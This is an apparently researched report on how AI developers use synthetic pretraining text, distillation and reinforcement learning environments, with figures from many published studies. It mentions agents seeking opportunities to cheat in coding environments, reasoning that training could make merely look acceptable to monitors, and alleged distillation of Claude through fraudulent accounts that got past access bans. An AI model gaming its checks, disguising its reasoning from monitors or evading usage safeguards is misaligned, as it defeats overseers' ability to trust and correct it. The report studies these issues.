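Generating ten versions of the developer's 1 billion tokens would take a modest amount of computing time. Using a small generator, Niklaus and colleagues produced about 33 million tokens per hour on each graphics chip. At that rate, the ten versions would take about 300 chip-hours. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, they would take about 9,000 chip-hours at the speed the paper reports for an earlier dataset.

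Rephrased text is worth much less than the same amount of new human text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2026) measured the difference by training models with 300 million parameters, starting from 200 million tokens of web text and setting no limit on computing power. They compared the models by loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it has not seen. The best model trained only on the original text, with the number of repetitions carefully tuned, reached a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rephrasings of every document lowered the loss to 3.41, and more rephrasings seemed unlikely to help much.

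The team estimates that a developer would need 1.48 times as much human text to get the same improvement without rephrasing. The 32 versions totaled about 3.7 billion tokens, judging by their average length. They were worth about as much as 96 million new human tokens, or one for every 39 generated. If the 1.48 ratio also held for the developer's reference text, which nobody has shown, 32 rephrasings would be worth about 480 million extra human tokens.

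The arrangement of the text matters too. Kim and colleagues joined all the versions of a document into one "megadocument", with the original at the end, and the gain rose from 1.48 to 1.64 times. The original may work best at the end because it is usually more detailed than the rephrasings, so predicting it from them is harder and teaches the model more than the reverse. A second method split each document into pieces and inserted a model's explanation of how each piece leads to the next. This reached 1.80 times, and both methods showed less sign of levelling off.

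The generator was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is far larger than the student and was trained on vastly more than 200 million tokens, so some of the improvement could come from knowledge passed from the generator to the student. Kim and colleagues offer evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, but they did not train a generator from scratch on the same data, which would have settled the question.

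*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its method finds pairs of related documents in the training data, trains a model to write the second from the first, and then uses that model to write many new documents. In training runs of up to about 1 trillion tokens, adding these documents to the real text worked better than only repeating the real text. The real text was of higher quality and was worth repeating more than the synthetic text, but each repetition helped less than the last, so adding synthetic text still helped.

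### How much to mix in

Published estimates of the best synthetic share range from 12.5% to 80%.

| Source | Kind of synthetic text | Measure of success | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Rephrased web pages | Loss on human text | About 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Web pages turned into teaching formats | 12 benchmarks | 60–80% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | New documents related to real ones | Loss and question-answering benchmarks | 12.5% at 3 billion parameters, 25% at 6 billion |

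Kang and colleagues at Meta ran the largest of the three studies, training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web pages, but a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in long training runs. Textbook-style chapters written from keywords did worse than rephrased pages. Training on these chapters alone was notably worse than training on web pages, though a mixture with one-third textbook-style text overtook web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens.

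Part of the speed-up of 5 to 10 times may have come from replacing messy text with clean text, because Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages as their baseline. A developer that already filters its web pages well would probably gain less. The figure of 30% for the best share is also approximate. The finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so the estimate seems to come from interpolation and the earlier tests at 33%.

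Niklaus and colleagues at Hugging Face used filtered web text and still found that a higher share of synthetic text worked best. At that share, their models' average score rose from 13.8 to 16.8, and any share from 10% to 90% beat the baseline. Their result probably differs from Meta's mostly because the two teams measured different things. Meta tested how well models predict ordinary human writing, which favours training on ordinary human writing. Hugging Face tested how well models answer questions, after training them on text that a generator had rewritten as questions and answers, tables or tutorials.

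Niklaus and colleagues recognise this problem and warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the test. One of their formats raised the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to a 12-benchmark average. The same format lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but mixing in real web text recovered some of that ability. The models averaged 12.32 with tutorials alone and 14.30 with an equal amount of web text added.

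The format of the synthetic text also made a large difference. Mathematics problems scored 15.31 and tables 14.83, while a Wikipedia-style paraphrase scored 13.14, below DCLM's 13.77. Plain rewording may therefore be worse than selecting better web pages.

The size of the generator mattered little. Niklaus and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 27 billion (15.31 against 14.76). Kang and colleagues found that 8 billion parameters were better than 3 billion, but that 70 billion did not improve results further and sometimes made them worse. Variety in the generated text may explain part of this. Niklaus and colleagues also compared two generators of equal size. One followed the instructions perfectly but began 115 of 1,000 samples with the same text. The other finished only 68% of its solutions but almost never repeated an opening,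 and the model trained on its text performed better.

It is much less clear how the best share of synthetic text changes as models grow. In Meta's experiments, larger models tolerated less synthetic text. *Continually self-improving AI* found the opposite, with the best share doubling between 3 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model did best with the highest share tested, so its true optimum could be higher still. The two works used different kinds of synthetic text, and neither tested models above 6 billion parameters, so neither is a safe guide to a model a hundred times larger.

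The K2 Team's scaling laws predicted that the ranking of its candidate mixtures in small models would reverse at full size, so it chose the mixture richest in web text, which had scored lowest in the small models. It did not test the predicted reversal by training the other mixtures at full size.

Even for *K2-Horizon*, the synthetic share is hard to determine. In the chosen mixture, 44.8% of the tokens came from four mostly synthetic categories: worked mathematics, programming tasks, example answers, and texts written from retrieved documents. That is 9.9 trillion of 22 trillion tokens, very close to the team's figure of about 10 trillion. But the web category also included NVIDIA's collections, and about three-quarters of the tokens the team kept from them were synthetic. If the team's figure covers only the four categories, models wrote well over 10 trillion of the tokens.

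The clearest gains come from synthetic text aimed at a specific gap. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that adding synthetic legal text to the pretraining of a smaller model raised its average on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) studies how a model can learn the contents of particular documents. Training on both synthetic documents and synthetic questions about them kept improving results up to 700 million tokens, and each doubling of the data brought roughly the same improvement. These results are on narrow tasks and don't show how much synthetic text improves a model overall.

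### Model collapse

If models learn from the output of earlier models, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Researchers call this model collapse. One cause is random sampling. Suppose one web page in a thousand uses a certain dialect, and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 pages, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the dialect. In that case, a model trained only on those pages cannot learn the dialect, and neither can later models trained only on their predecessors' output.

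Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a 2024 Nature paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this over several generations. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was much smaller.

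Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the experiment had discarded nearly all earlier data in each round, whereas real developers keep their human text and add to it. They compared the two policies mathematically for linear regression, a much simpler model. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large. If each generation's data is added to the existing data, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole and adds less error. The error is then multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, a sum that is about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Small models of text, images and molecules behaved in much the same way.

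The reply rules out the most alarming conclusion, that any training on model output must eventually ruin the models, but it doesn't show that synthetic text is harmless. Kang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which a synthetic share as low as 1% could cause collapse in a small model trained on simple stories. In Kang and colleagues' own, much larger experiments, rephrased text caused no deterioration, which contradicts the earlier result for that kind of text. Textbook-style text did raise the loss in several subject areas, especially in short training runs, and Kang and colleagues consider this largely consistent with the predictions of collapse. The difference makes sense, since a rephrased page is still based on something a person wrote.

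Their experiments cover only one generation, but developers have already gone further. The K2 Team's models learned from text written by Qwen3, which Niklaus and colleagues list among the models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. The K2 Team's benchmark scores show no sign of collapse, but benchmarks mostly test common knowledge and skills, and rare ones would disappear first. Nobody has published a test of several generations near this scale with human text kept in the mix.

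### What closed developers have not said

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed how much of their pretraining data is synthetic, or which source pages, instructions and filters they use to produce it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies check rewritten pages against their sources, as Moonshot does, or leave most errors in, as the K2 Team does.

The most important missing measurement is a comparison of very large models trained with and without synthetic text. A closed developer could run this comparison at a size that no university can afford, but if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has done so, it has not published the result. Open researchers therefore have to estimate the effect at the largest scales from models with a few billion parameters, even though their results disagree about whether larger models need more synthetic text or less.

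Companies that publish more still leave gaps. Moonshot described and tested its rephrasing method, but didn't say what share of Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens was synthetic. *Kimi K3* (2026), on the successor model, attributes an improvement in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times to several changes to the model's design together with "refined training and data recipes". The figure doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the design, so it can't be used as evidence for better data.

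Suppliers' claims are also difficult to check. DatologyAI, which made the 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity models, reports in *BeyondWeb* that its text outperforms NVIDIA's. Niklaus and colleagues tried two of DatologyAI's prompts and found that neither beat good web text. Two prompts are only part of the company's process, so the test does not refute the claim. Outsiders cannot run this kind of check at all on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

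If a developer published only the share of synthetic text in its pretraining data, readers still couldn't tell whether that text helped or hurt the model. In Meta's experiments, using one-third rephrased text greatly sped up training, while using two-thirds textbook-style text was worse than using no synthetic text. The effect of a 50% share would depend on how much of the synthetic text was rephrased from human-written pages.

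## Training new models on the outputs of stronger ones

A very capable model can cost too much to run for most customers. Developers use distillation to pass much of its ability to a smaller model, and to combine several specialist models into one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes making cheaper models by distillation as routine among leading developers. Chinese developers have published far more about how they distill models, including formulas, costs and comparisons with reinforcement learning.

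### Copying probabilities or copying text

When a student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, the usual measure of the mismatch between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, the loss at one position in the text is

loss = Σ p(v) × ln [p(v) / q(v)]

where Σ means adding up the results for all tokens. The loss is zero when the student agrees with the teacher on every token.

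Suppose both models have reached the end of an algebra exercise and must write the value of x. For simplicity, all answers other than 3 and −3 count as a single token.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| −3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Training lowers the total by raising the student's probability for 3 and reducing the other two.

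A student trained only on the teacher's text learns less from each example than one that also sees the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher writes the answer 3, the example pushes the student towards complete certainty in 3, even if the teacher also gave −3 a 20% chance. Training on text still works, but it needs more examples. If the teacher answered the same question thousands of times, about a fifth of its answers would be −3, and the student would learn roughly the right probabilities from them.

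A student that learns only from the teacher's text also gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation provides that practice by having the teacher grade the student's own attempts. Developers then usually swap the two models in the formula, which gives the reverse KL loss, Σ q(v) × ln [q(v) / p(v)]. If a student puts 98% on 3 and 1% on each alternative, the original loss is 0.59 but the reverse loss is only 0.28. The reverse loss penalises a student lightly for concentrating on the teacher's most likely answer, but heavily for writing something to which the teacher gives almost no probability.

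Developers can use the two losses in turn. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a student with 4 billion parameters first learned from 20,000 solutions by a larger model, using the original loss together with ordinary next-token training. It then attempted each of 50,000 other questions four times and learned from those attempts with the reverse loss.

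### Copying the working, and checking it first

A student model can learn from the teacher's full reasoning or only from its final answers. If the teacher writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before "x = 3", the full text gives the student 5,000 predictions to learn from, while the answer alone gives it only a few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same reason why distillation is more efficient than reinforcement learning. The comparison slightly overstates distillation's advantage, because the student could already predict many of those 5,000 tokens.

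Teachers also make mistakes, so developers often discard outputs that fail a check. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when preparing the first training examples for its reasoning model R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An earlier model, R1-Zero, attempted thousands of questions several times each. DeepSeek kept the correct attempts that were in a readable format, and a third model then tidied the wording. *Search2Skill* (2026) similarly keeps only the records of AI agents at work in which the teacher got the final answer right.

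The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba filtered the data for the first stage of reasoning training in its Qwen3 family. Besides checking the answers, Alibaba removed solutions that repeated themselves, appeared to guess, switched language or reached a summary that contradicted the reasoning. It also dropped questions that an older model could answer without reasoning.

Checking solutions and discarding the wrong ones leaves mostly easy material if the developer makes the same number of attempts at every question. A teacher might solve an easy question every time but a hard one only once in 20 attempts, so the developer would need about 20 attempts for each usable solution to the hard one.

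### How much better than reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025, when it released small models trained to reason on text generated by R1. It built them from open-weight models by Alibaba and Meta. The Alibaba-based ones were trained on about 800,000 samples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on any of the released small models, but reported that they performed better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning.

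Others have since made similar comparisons. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects the averages from DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* adds a third case. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a contrary result. The benchmarks differ between rows, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Student | Distillation | Reinforcement learning |
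|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's test, 32 billion parameters | 71.55 | 58.45 |
| Mistral's test, 24 billion | 60.71 | 58.91 |
| Alibaba's test, 8 billion | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Later retest, 32 billion | 91.4 | 93.6 (best run), 85.1 (weaker run) |

The retest in the last row weakens DeepSeek's result in the first. The distilled model in the retest also learned from R1 and started from an Alibaba model of the same size, but it scored lower than a model from a better reinforcement learning run. The two reinforcement learning runs in the last row differ by 8.5 points, possibly because the weaker one used questions that were too easy. DeepSeek's 13-point gap may therefore be partly due to a poor reinforcement learning run. In the retest, reinforcement learning also beat distillation in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

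Alibaba's test is the most informative because Alibaba also reported the computing time. It trained the same starting model in two ways. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to reach 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 67.6%. But the starting model had already learned from a teacher's text, so the test compares two ways of continuing after distillation. The 1,800 GPU-hours are also far too few to include training the teacher.

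Adding reinforcement learning after distillation doesn't always help a small model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several such attempts on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that only one, DeepScaleR, robustly improved it across benchmarks.

These results support using distillation to improve a small model with little compute when a much better model already exists. They provide little evidence about how to train the best model in the first place. DeepSeek needed reinforcement learning to produce R1 before it could train smaller models on R1's outputs.

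### From specialists to one general model

Reinforcement learning in one area can make a model worse in another. One remedy is to train a separate specialist model for each area and then distil them all into a single model, which may be as large as the specialists.

DeepSeek has published two versions of this approach. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it trained copies of one base model as specialists, each with a large amount of reinforcement learning in its own area. The six main areas were mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. The specialists then generated the training data for the final model. A model trained on this data performed only marginally below the specialists, and a further round of reinforcement learning across all areas effectively closed the gap. DeepSeek says that post-training as a whole used more than 10% as much computing as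 pretraining.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on-policy distillation replaces that combined round of reinforcement learning. The student writes attempts and learns from more than ten teachers by minimising

loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacher i)

where KL is the reverse loss described above and wᵢ is the weight of each teacher. DeepSeek intends the student to follow the mathematics teacher on mathematics tasks and the programming teacher on programming tasks.

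Many developers use an approximation that takes less computation. It scores only the token the student actually wrote, using ln(p/q). In the algebra example, a student that wrote 3 would score ln(0.70/0.40), or +0.56, and one that wrote −3 would score −0.69. These scores are correct on average but vary widely, and DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable. It therefore compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000. Storing these probabilities for every teacher would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the output of each teacher's last hidden layer and recomputes the probabilities from it.

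DeepSeek says it made the change because distillation avoids the loss of performance common when developers merge parameters directly or run reinforcement learning on everything at once. It does not publish scores from a V4 model trained the old way, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A merge can also fail because of technical mistakes. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a model called Metis-1.6, describes a final training stage meant to combine four specialist models. Because of how the team had divided the data among its chips, the run updated the model only once, at a tenth of the intended learning rate. Automatic clean-up had also deleted the best version of the reasoning specialist, so a weaker version served as a teacher. Scores rose slightly, from 12% to 21% on one mathematics competition, but the merged model did not match the best specialists. With only one update,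 the result is weak evidence against the method, and the team now plans a run with 40 to 80.

### The case of Claude 3.5 Opus

The best-known claim about an unreleased teacher concerns Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic announced in 2024 but did not release. Some observers took this as a sign that larger models had stopped improving. In December 2024, Patel, Nishball and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Scaling Laws* that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that Anthropic had used it to write synthetic data and score answers for the "new" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model released in October. They argued that releasing Opus made no economic sense when a much cheaper model could have much of the benefit.

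Patel and colleagues state this as fact but name no source or document. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted the claim a week later without corroborating it. The economic argument is sound, but it shows only that Anthropic had a reason to do this.

Seven weeks after the SemiAnalysis article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that, "contrary to some rumors", 3.5 Sonnet was not trained "in any way that involved a larger or ...". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a rejection of the Opus story.

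The denial may cover only the first of the two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were released in June and October 2024. The SemiAnalysis claim is about the second. Amodei wrote that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, or roughly February to April 2024. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that it came out 15 months after GPT-4, which means June. If he meant these dates literally, he was describing the first model, and his statement could be true even if Opus had helped to train the second. But the rumour he mentioned was probably the SemiAnalysis one, and a reader would naturally take "3.5 Sonnet" to mean the second model, which was then on sale. The public evidence doesn't settle which model he meant.

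Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5 has since confirmed that the company uses unreleased models to make training data. This makes the SemiAnalysis account more plausible than it was in 2024 but doesn't show that 3.5 Opus was a teacher, or that any unreleased teacher was larger than its student.

### Distillation between companies

A developer can also collect text from a competitor's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

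| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |

Anthropic attributed the accounts "with high confidence", using IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

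Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. DeepSeek had answered an older version of this accusation in 2025, during peer review of the R1 paper for Nature. It told referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although web pages in its pretraining data might contain text those models had written. That answer doesn't cover later models or the use of Claude.

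Anthropic's evidence that the traffic was coordinated seems fairly strong, but outsiders cannot inspect the logs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported the figures as Anthropic's claims and did not independently confirm them. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion, because it supports US limits on chip exports to China and used the same announcement to argue that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

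The figures do not establish that, because they count exchanges, and a single exchange could be a long solution or one small step by an agent. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 26 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the pretraining text for *K2-Horizon*, but a very large set for post-training, where DeepSeek trained its student models on only 800,000 samples. MiniMax could therefore have gained a lot. DeepSeek's share is less than 1% of the total and looks too small to explain much of its progress, unless the exchanges were unusually valuable or Anthropic missed others. A proper measurement would compare a model trained with Claude's text to one trained without it, and only the accused companies could run that comparison.

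Some of the alleged use was not distillation in the narrow sense. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria, which would make Claude a verifier for reinforcement learning. Companies might also have used Claude to write practice tasks. Fortune observed that the line between misconduct and standard industry practice is blurred. Developers routinely distil their own models, and the dispute is mainly about permission and how the companies gained access.

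### Why developers hide the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. DeepSeek let users read R1's traces, whereas OpenAI had hidden those of its earlier model o1. Amodei called this difference a user-interface choice, unrelated to the model itself. But it matters a great deal to competitors, because a student model learns far more from a full trace than from the answer alone.

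When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning traces from users. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the traces for signs of bad behaviour. Monitoring works best if training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look acceptable, but that reasoning may then be unsuitable to show customers. Because all these reasons favour hiding the traces, the decision alone doesn't show how much the fear of copying contributed.

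Hiding a model's reasoning traces gives only partial protection. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. The resulting text may be useful for training even if it differs from the original reasoning. A competitor can also do without traces, either by using the model's answers as an answer key for its own reinforcement learning or by having the model grade a student model's attempts.

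Developers have therefore added other defences. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic introduced classifiers to detect distillation attempts. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose answers are less useful for training a competing model.

### What a student's own compute leaves out

Outsiders often judge a developer's efficiency by comparing a model's performance with the computing power used to train it, which is misleading if the model learned from an unreleased teacher. Suppose training a student takes 10 units of compute, and a model trained without a teacher would need 40 to perform as well. An outsider who knows only about the student would conclude that the developer had become four times as efficient. But if the teacher took 200 units, the developer used 210 units in total.

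The saving may still be real. If the same teacher trains ten students, its share is 20 units per student, and each student takes 30 units in total instead of 40. The true gain in efficiency is then about a third rather than fourfold. An outsider can't calculate this gain without knowing how many units the teacher took and how many students it trained.

Generating the training text also takes compute, including for the attempts the developer discards. Developers may do some of this work on chips that aren't reserved for training. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that at least one developer, which it does not name, makes synthetic data on chips that would otherwise sit idle when customer demand is low. An estimate based on the developer's training cluster would leave out that compute.

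The wording of Amodei's denial affects how to read the cost he gave in the same passage for training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "a few $10M's". If Anthropic used no larger model in the training, that figure is a fair guide to what such a model cost. But if it used Opus to help train the October version, the figure leaves out what was probably the most expensive part of that version's training.

An unreleased teacher model can also make progress look slower than it is. In late 2024, the fact that Claude 3.5 Opus had not been released seemed to support the view that larger models no longer brought much improvement. If the SemiAnalysis account is right, the model had improved as expected, but Anthropic had a more profitable use for it. Anthropic has published no benchmark scores for 3.5 Opus, so the lack of a release is poor evidence for either view.

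## Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked

The developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to distil from, but it can still improve its model by training it on tasks whose results a verifier can check. Chinese developers have published the formulas for this training and, more recently, detailed accounts of how they make the tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published far less, and much of what outsiders know about their tasks comes from analysts and from the companies that sell such tasks.

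### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1 with the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm. GRPO favours attempts that score above their group's average and rescales the differences from that average.

The rescaled difference is the advantage, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an algebra exercise, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and two succeed. The mean is 0.25. Two scores are 0.75 above it and six are 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8], or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

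The algorithm also limits how much the model can change. Once a good attempt has become more likely by a set factor, raising its probability further brings no benefit. A small penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which software treats as zero. The model learns nothing from the scores, but the developer has still spent computing power on eight attempts. How often this happens depends on how hard the task is for the model.

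| Success rate on the task | Chance that eight attempts all get the same score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

More attempts help with hard tasks, but slowly. At a success rate of 1%, 64 attempts still have a 53% chance of producing nothing useful, and they use eight times as much compute as eight attempts.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to waste fewer attempts. One method predicts which tasks will produce identical scores and skips them. Another makes a few trial attempts first, then devotes most attempts to tasks of moderate difficulty. These methods find the useful tasks in a collection but don't add any. As the model improves, it begins to always solve tasks that it used to solve half the time, so the developer keeps needing harder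 ones.

### From answer keys to working computers

DeepSeek published R1-Zero in January 2025, and its training now looks simple. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. All the rewards were rule-based. A program compared mathematical answers with the key, test cases checked code, and the model received a separate reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

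R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. It also trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on human and AI judgements.

More recent reports are mostly about agents, whose training tasks need a working computer as well as a question. DeepSeek's latest report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is unusually open about where the effort went. It reports no new post-training algorithm and credits "essentially all of the observed gains" to better synthetic data and environments. The unchanged algorithm makes this plausible, but comparing V4.1-Flash with V4-Flash can't prove it, because the newer model also has nearly twice as many parameters, a new design and better pretraining data.

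DeepSeek builds its coding tasks from difficult sessions with its staff and partners, and from popular public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. One AI agent checks that a project runs and that a program can test it, then picks a starting point and decides what a solution must achieve. Another sets up the files and tests and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several agents then attempt the task. An inspector reads the records of their attempts, looking for errors and opportunities to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what it finds or adjusts the difficulty. DeepSeek also trains its model to construct tasks, rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and free of serious flaws.

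To train the model for office work, the company imitates the interfaces of real business software. It also collects cases in which the model failed the company's staff and recreates those situations as training tasks.

Each attempt needs a sandbox, an isolated simulated computer on which the agent can do no lasting damage. DeepSeek ran millions of them at once. Moonshot used 51,219,741 sandboxes to train and evaluate Kimi K3, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The agent can spend about 98% of a sandbox's lifetime producing text, so Moonshot built a system that pauses the sandbox during that time. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one. An attempt that exceeded its token budget scored −1.

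Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) explains that live services change while web-search agents train, which makes learning less stable, and that every call to a paid service costs money. Alibaba's pipeline uses synthetic questions and synthetic records of agent behaviour at every stage.

These reports describe the training methods but don't include the materials needed to use them. *Agent World Model* (2026) notes that neither DeepSeek nor the Alibaba team had released its environments or the software that generated them. The project released its own pipeline, which has produced 1,000 simulated environments covering areas such as shopping, travel and finance. *QUEST* (2026), a university-led project, did the same for research agents that write reports with citations. It builds each task around a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should satisfy. Outsiders can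 therefore study how this kind of training works, but they can't repeat DeepSeek's training.

### What the leading American developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published a comparable recipe for their current models, and the EU summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic contain almost nothing about reinforcement learning.

Analysts have supplied some of the missing details. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites to train its ChatGPT Agent, that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and that individual research teams at Google choose what to buy. They estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training probably used less than 5% as much computing power as its pretraining. Kourabi and Patel present many of these statements as their own beliefs and rarely name a source. Even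 if all the statements are correct, they are mostly about purchasing and don't show how a company scores an attempt or how much any group of tasks improved a model.

### How suppliers build environments

Coding environments are in the greatest demand. Kourabi and Patel use an open dataset, SWE-rebench, to show how a developer can make them automatically. The process starts with 450,000 "pull requests", which are programmers' proposals to change a piece of software. Each pull request that fixes a fault comes with the faulty program, a description of the problem and a human solution, and the best ones also include tests.

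A language model writes instructions for installing the old version of the program. Software then runs the tests before and after the human fix is applied. At least one test must fail before the fix, all the failing tests must pass after it, and no test that passed before may fail. Fewer than 5% of the tasks, 21,336 in all, passed every filter. A model in training sees the faulty program and the description, and is rewarded if its own fix passes the same tests.

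A developer can get more tasks from each program by having a model insert faults into working code. Kourabi and Patel expect that leading developers combine the two methods. Published collections of coding tasks have tens of thousands of entries. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks for V3.2, according to Kourabi and Patel, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists 90,000.

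Other kinds of work need more human labour. Programmers copy the pages and buttons of a shopping site or an email service. Doctors, lawyers and accountants design tasks in their fields, write model solutions and decide what should earn a reward. If no program can check whether an answer is good, they may write a rubric for another AI model to apply.

### What environments cost

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling environments, and investors have continued to fund them. In July 2026, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million, partly from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026). In October, Plato raised $16 million to simulate whole jobs, from backers including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI (Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, 2026).

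Older data companies have also entered the environments market. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that Surge, which had revenue of $1.2 billion the year before, set up a unit to build environments. That revenue came from labelling data, so it does not measure the size of the environments market. The same article says that the start-up Mechanize was offering engineers salaries of up to $500,000 and was reportedly working with Anthropic.

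The most quoted spending figure is also about Anthropic. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects this to grow three to five times into 2026. That growth would still leave the total well below $1 billion. Wing VC has invested in Bespoke Labs, so it has no obvious reason to make the market look small. However, its estimate covers only coding and computer-use environments, and the discussion reported by The Information may not have led to contracts.

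Individual environments can be fairly cheap. A copy of a website often costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and the buyer can reuse it for later models. If it supports 200 tasks, it costs about $100 per task, not counting the cost of writing them.

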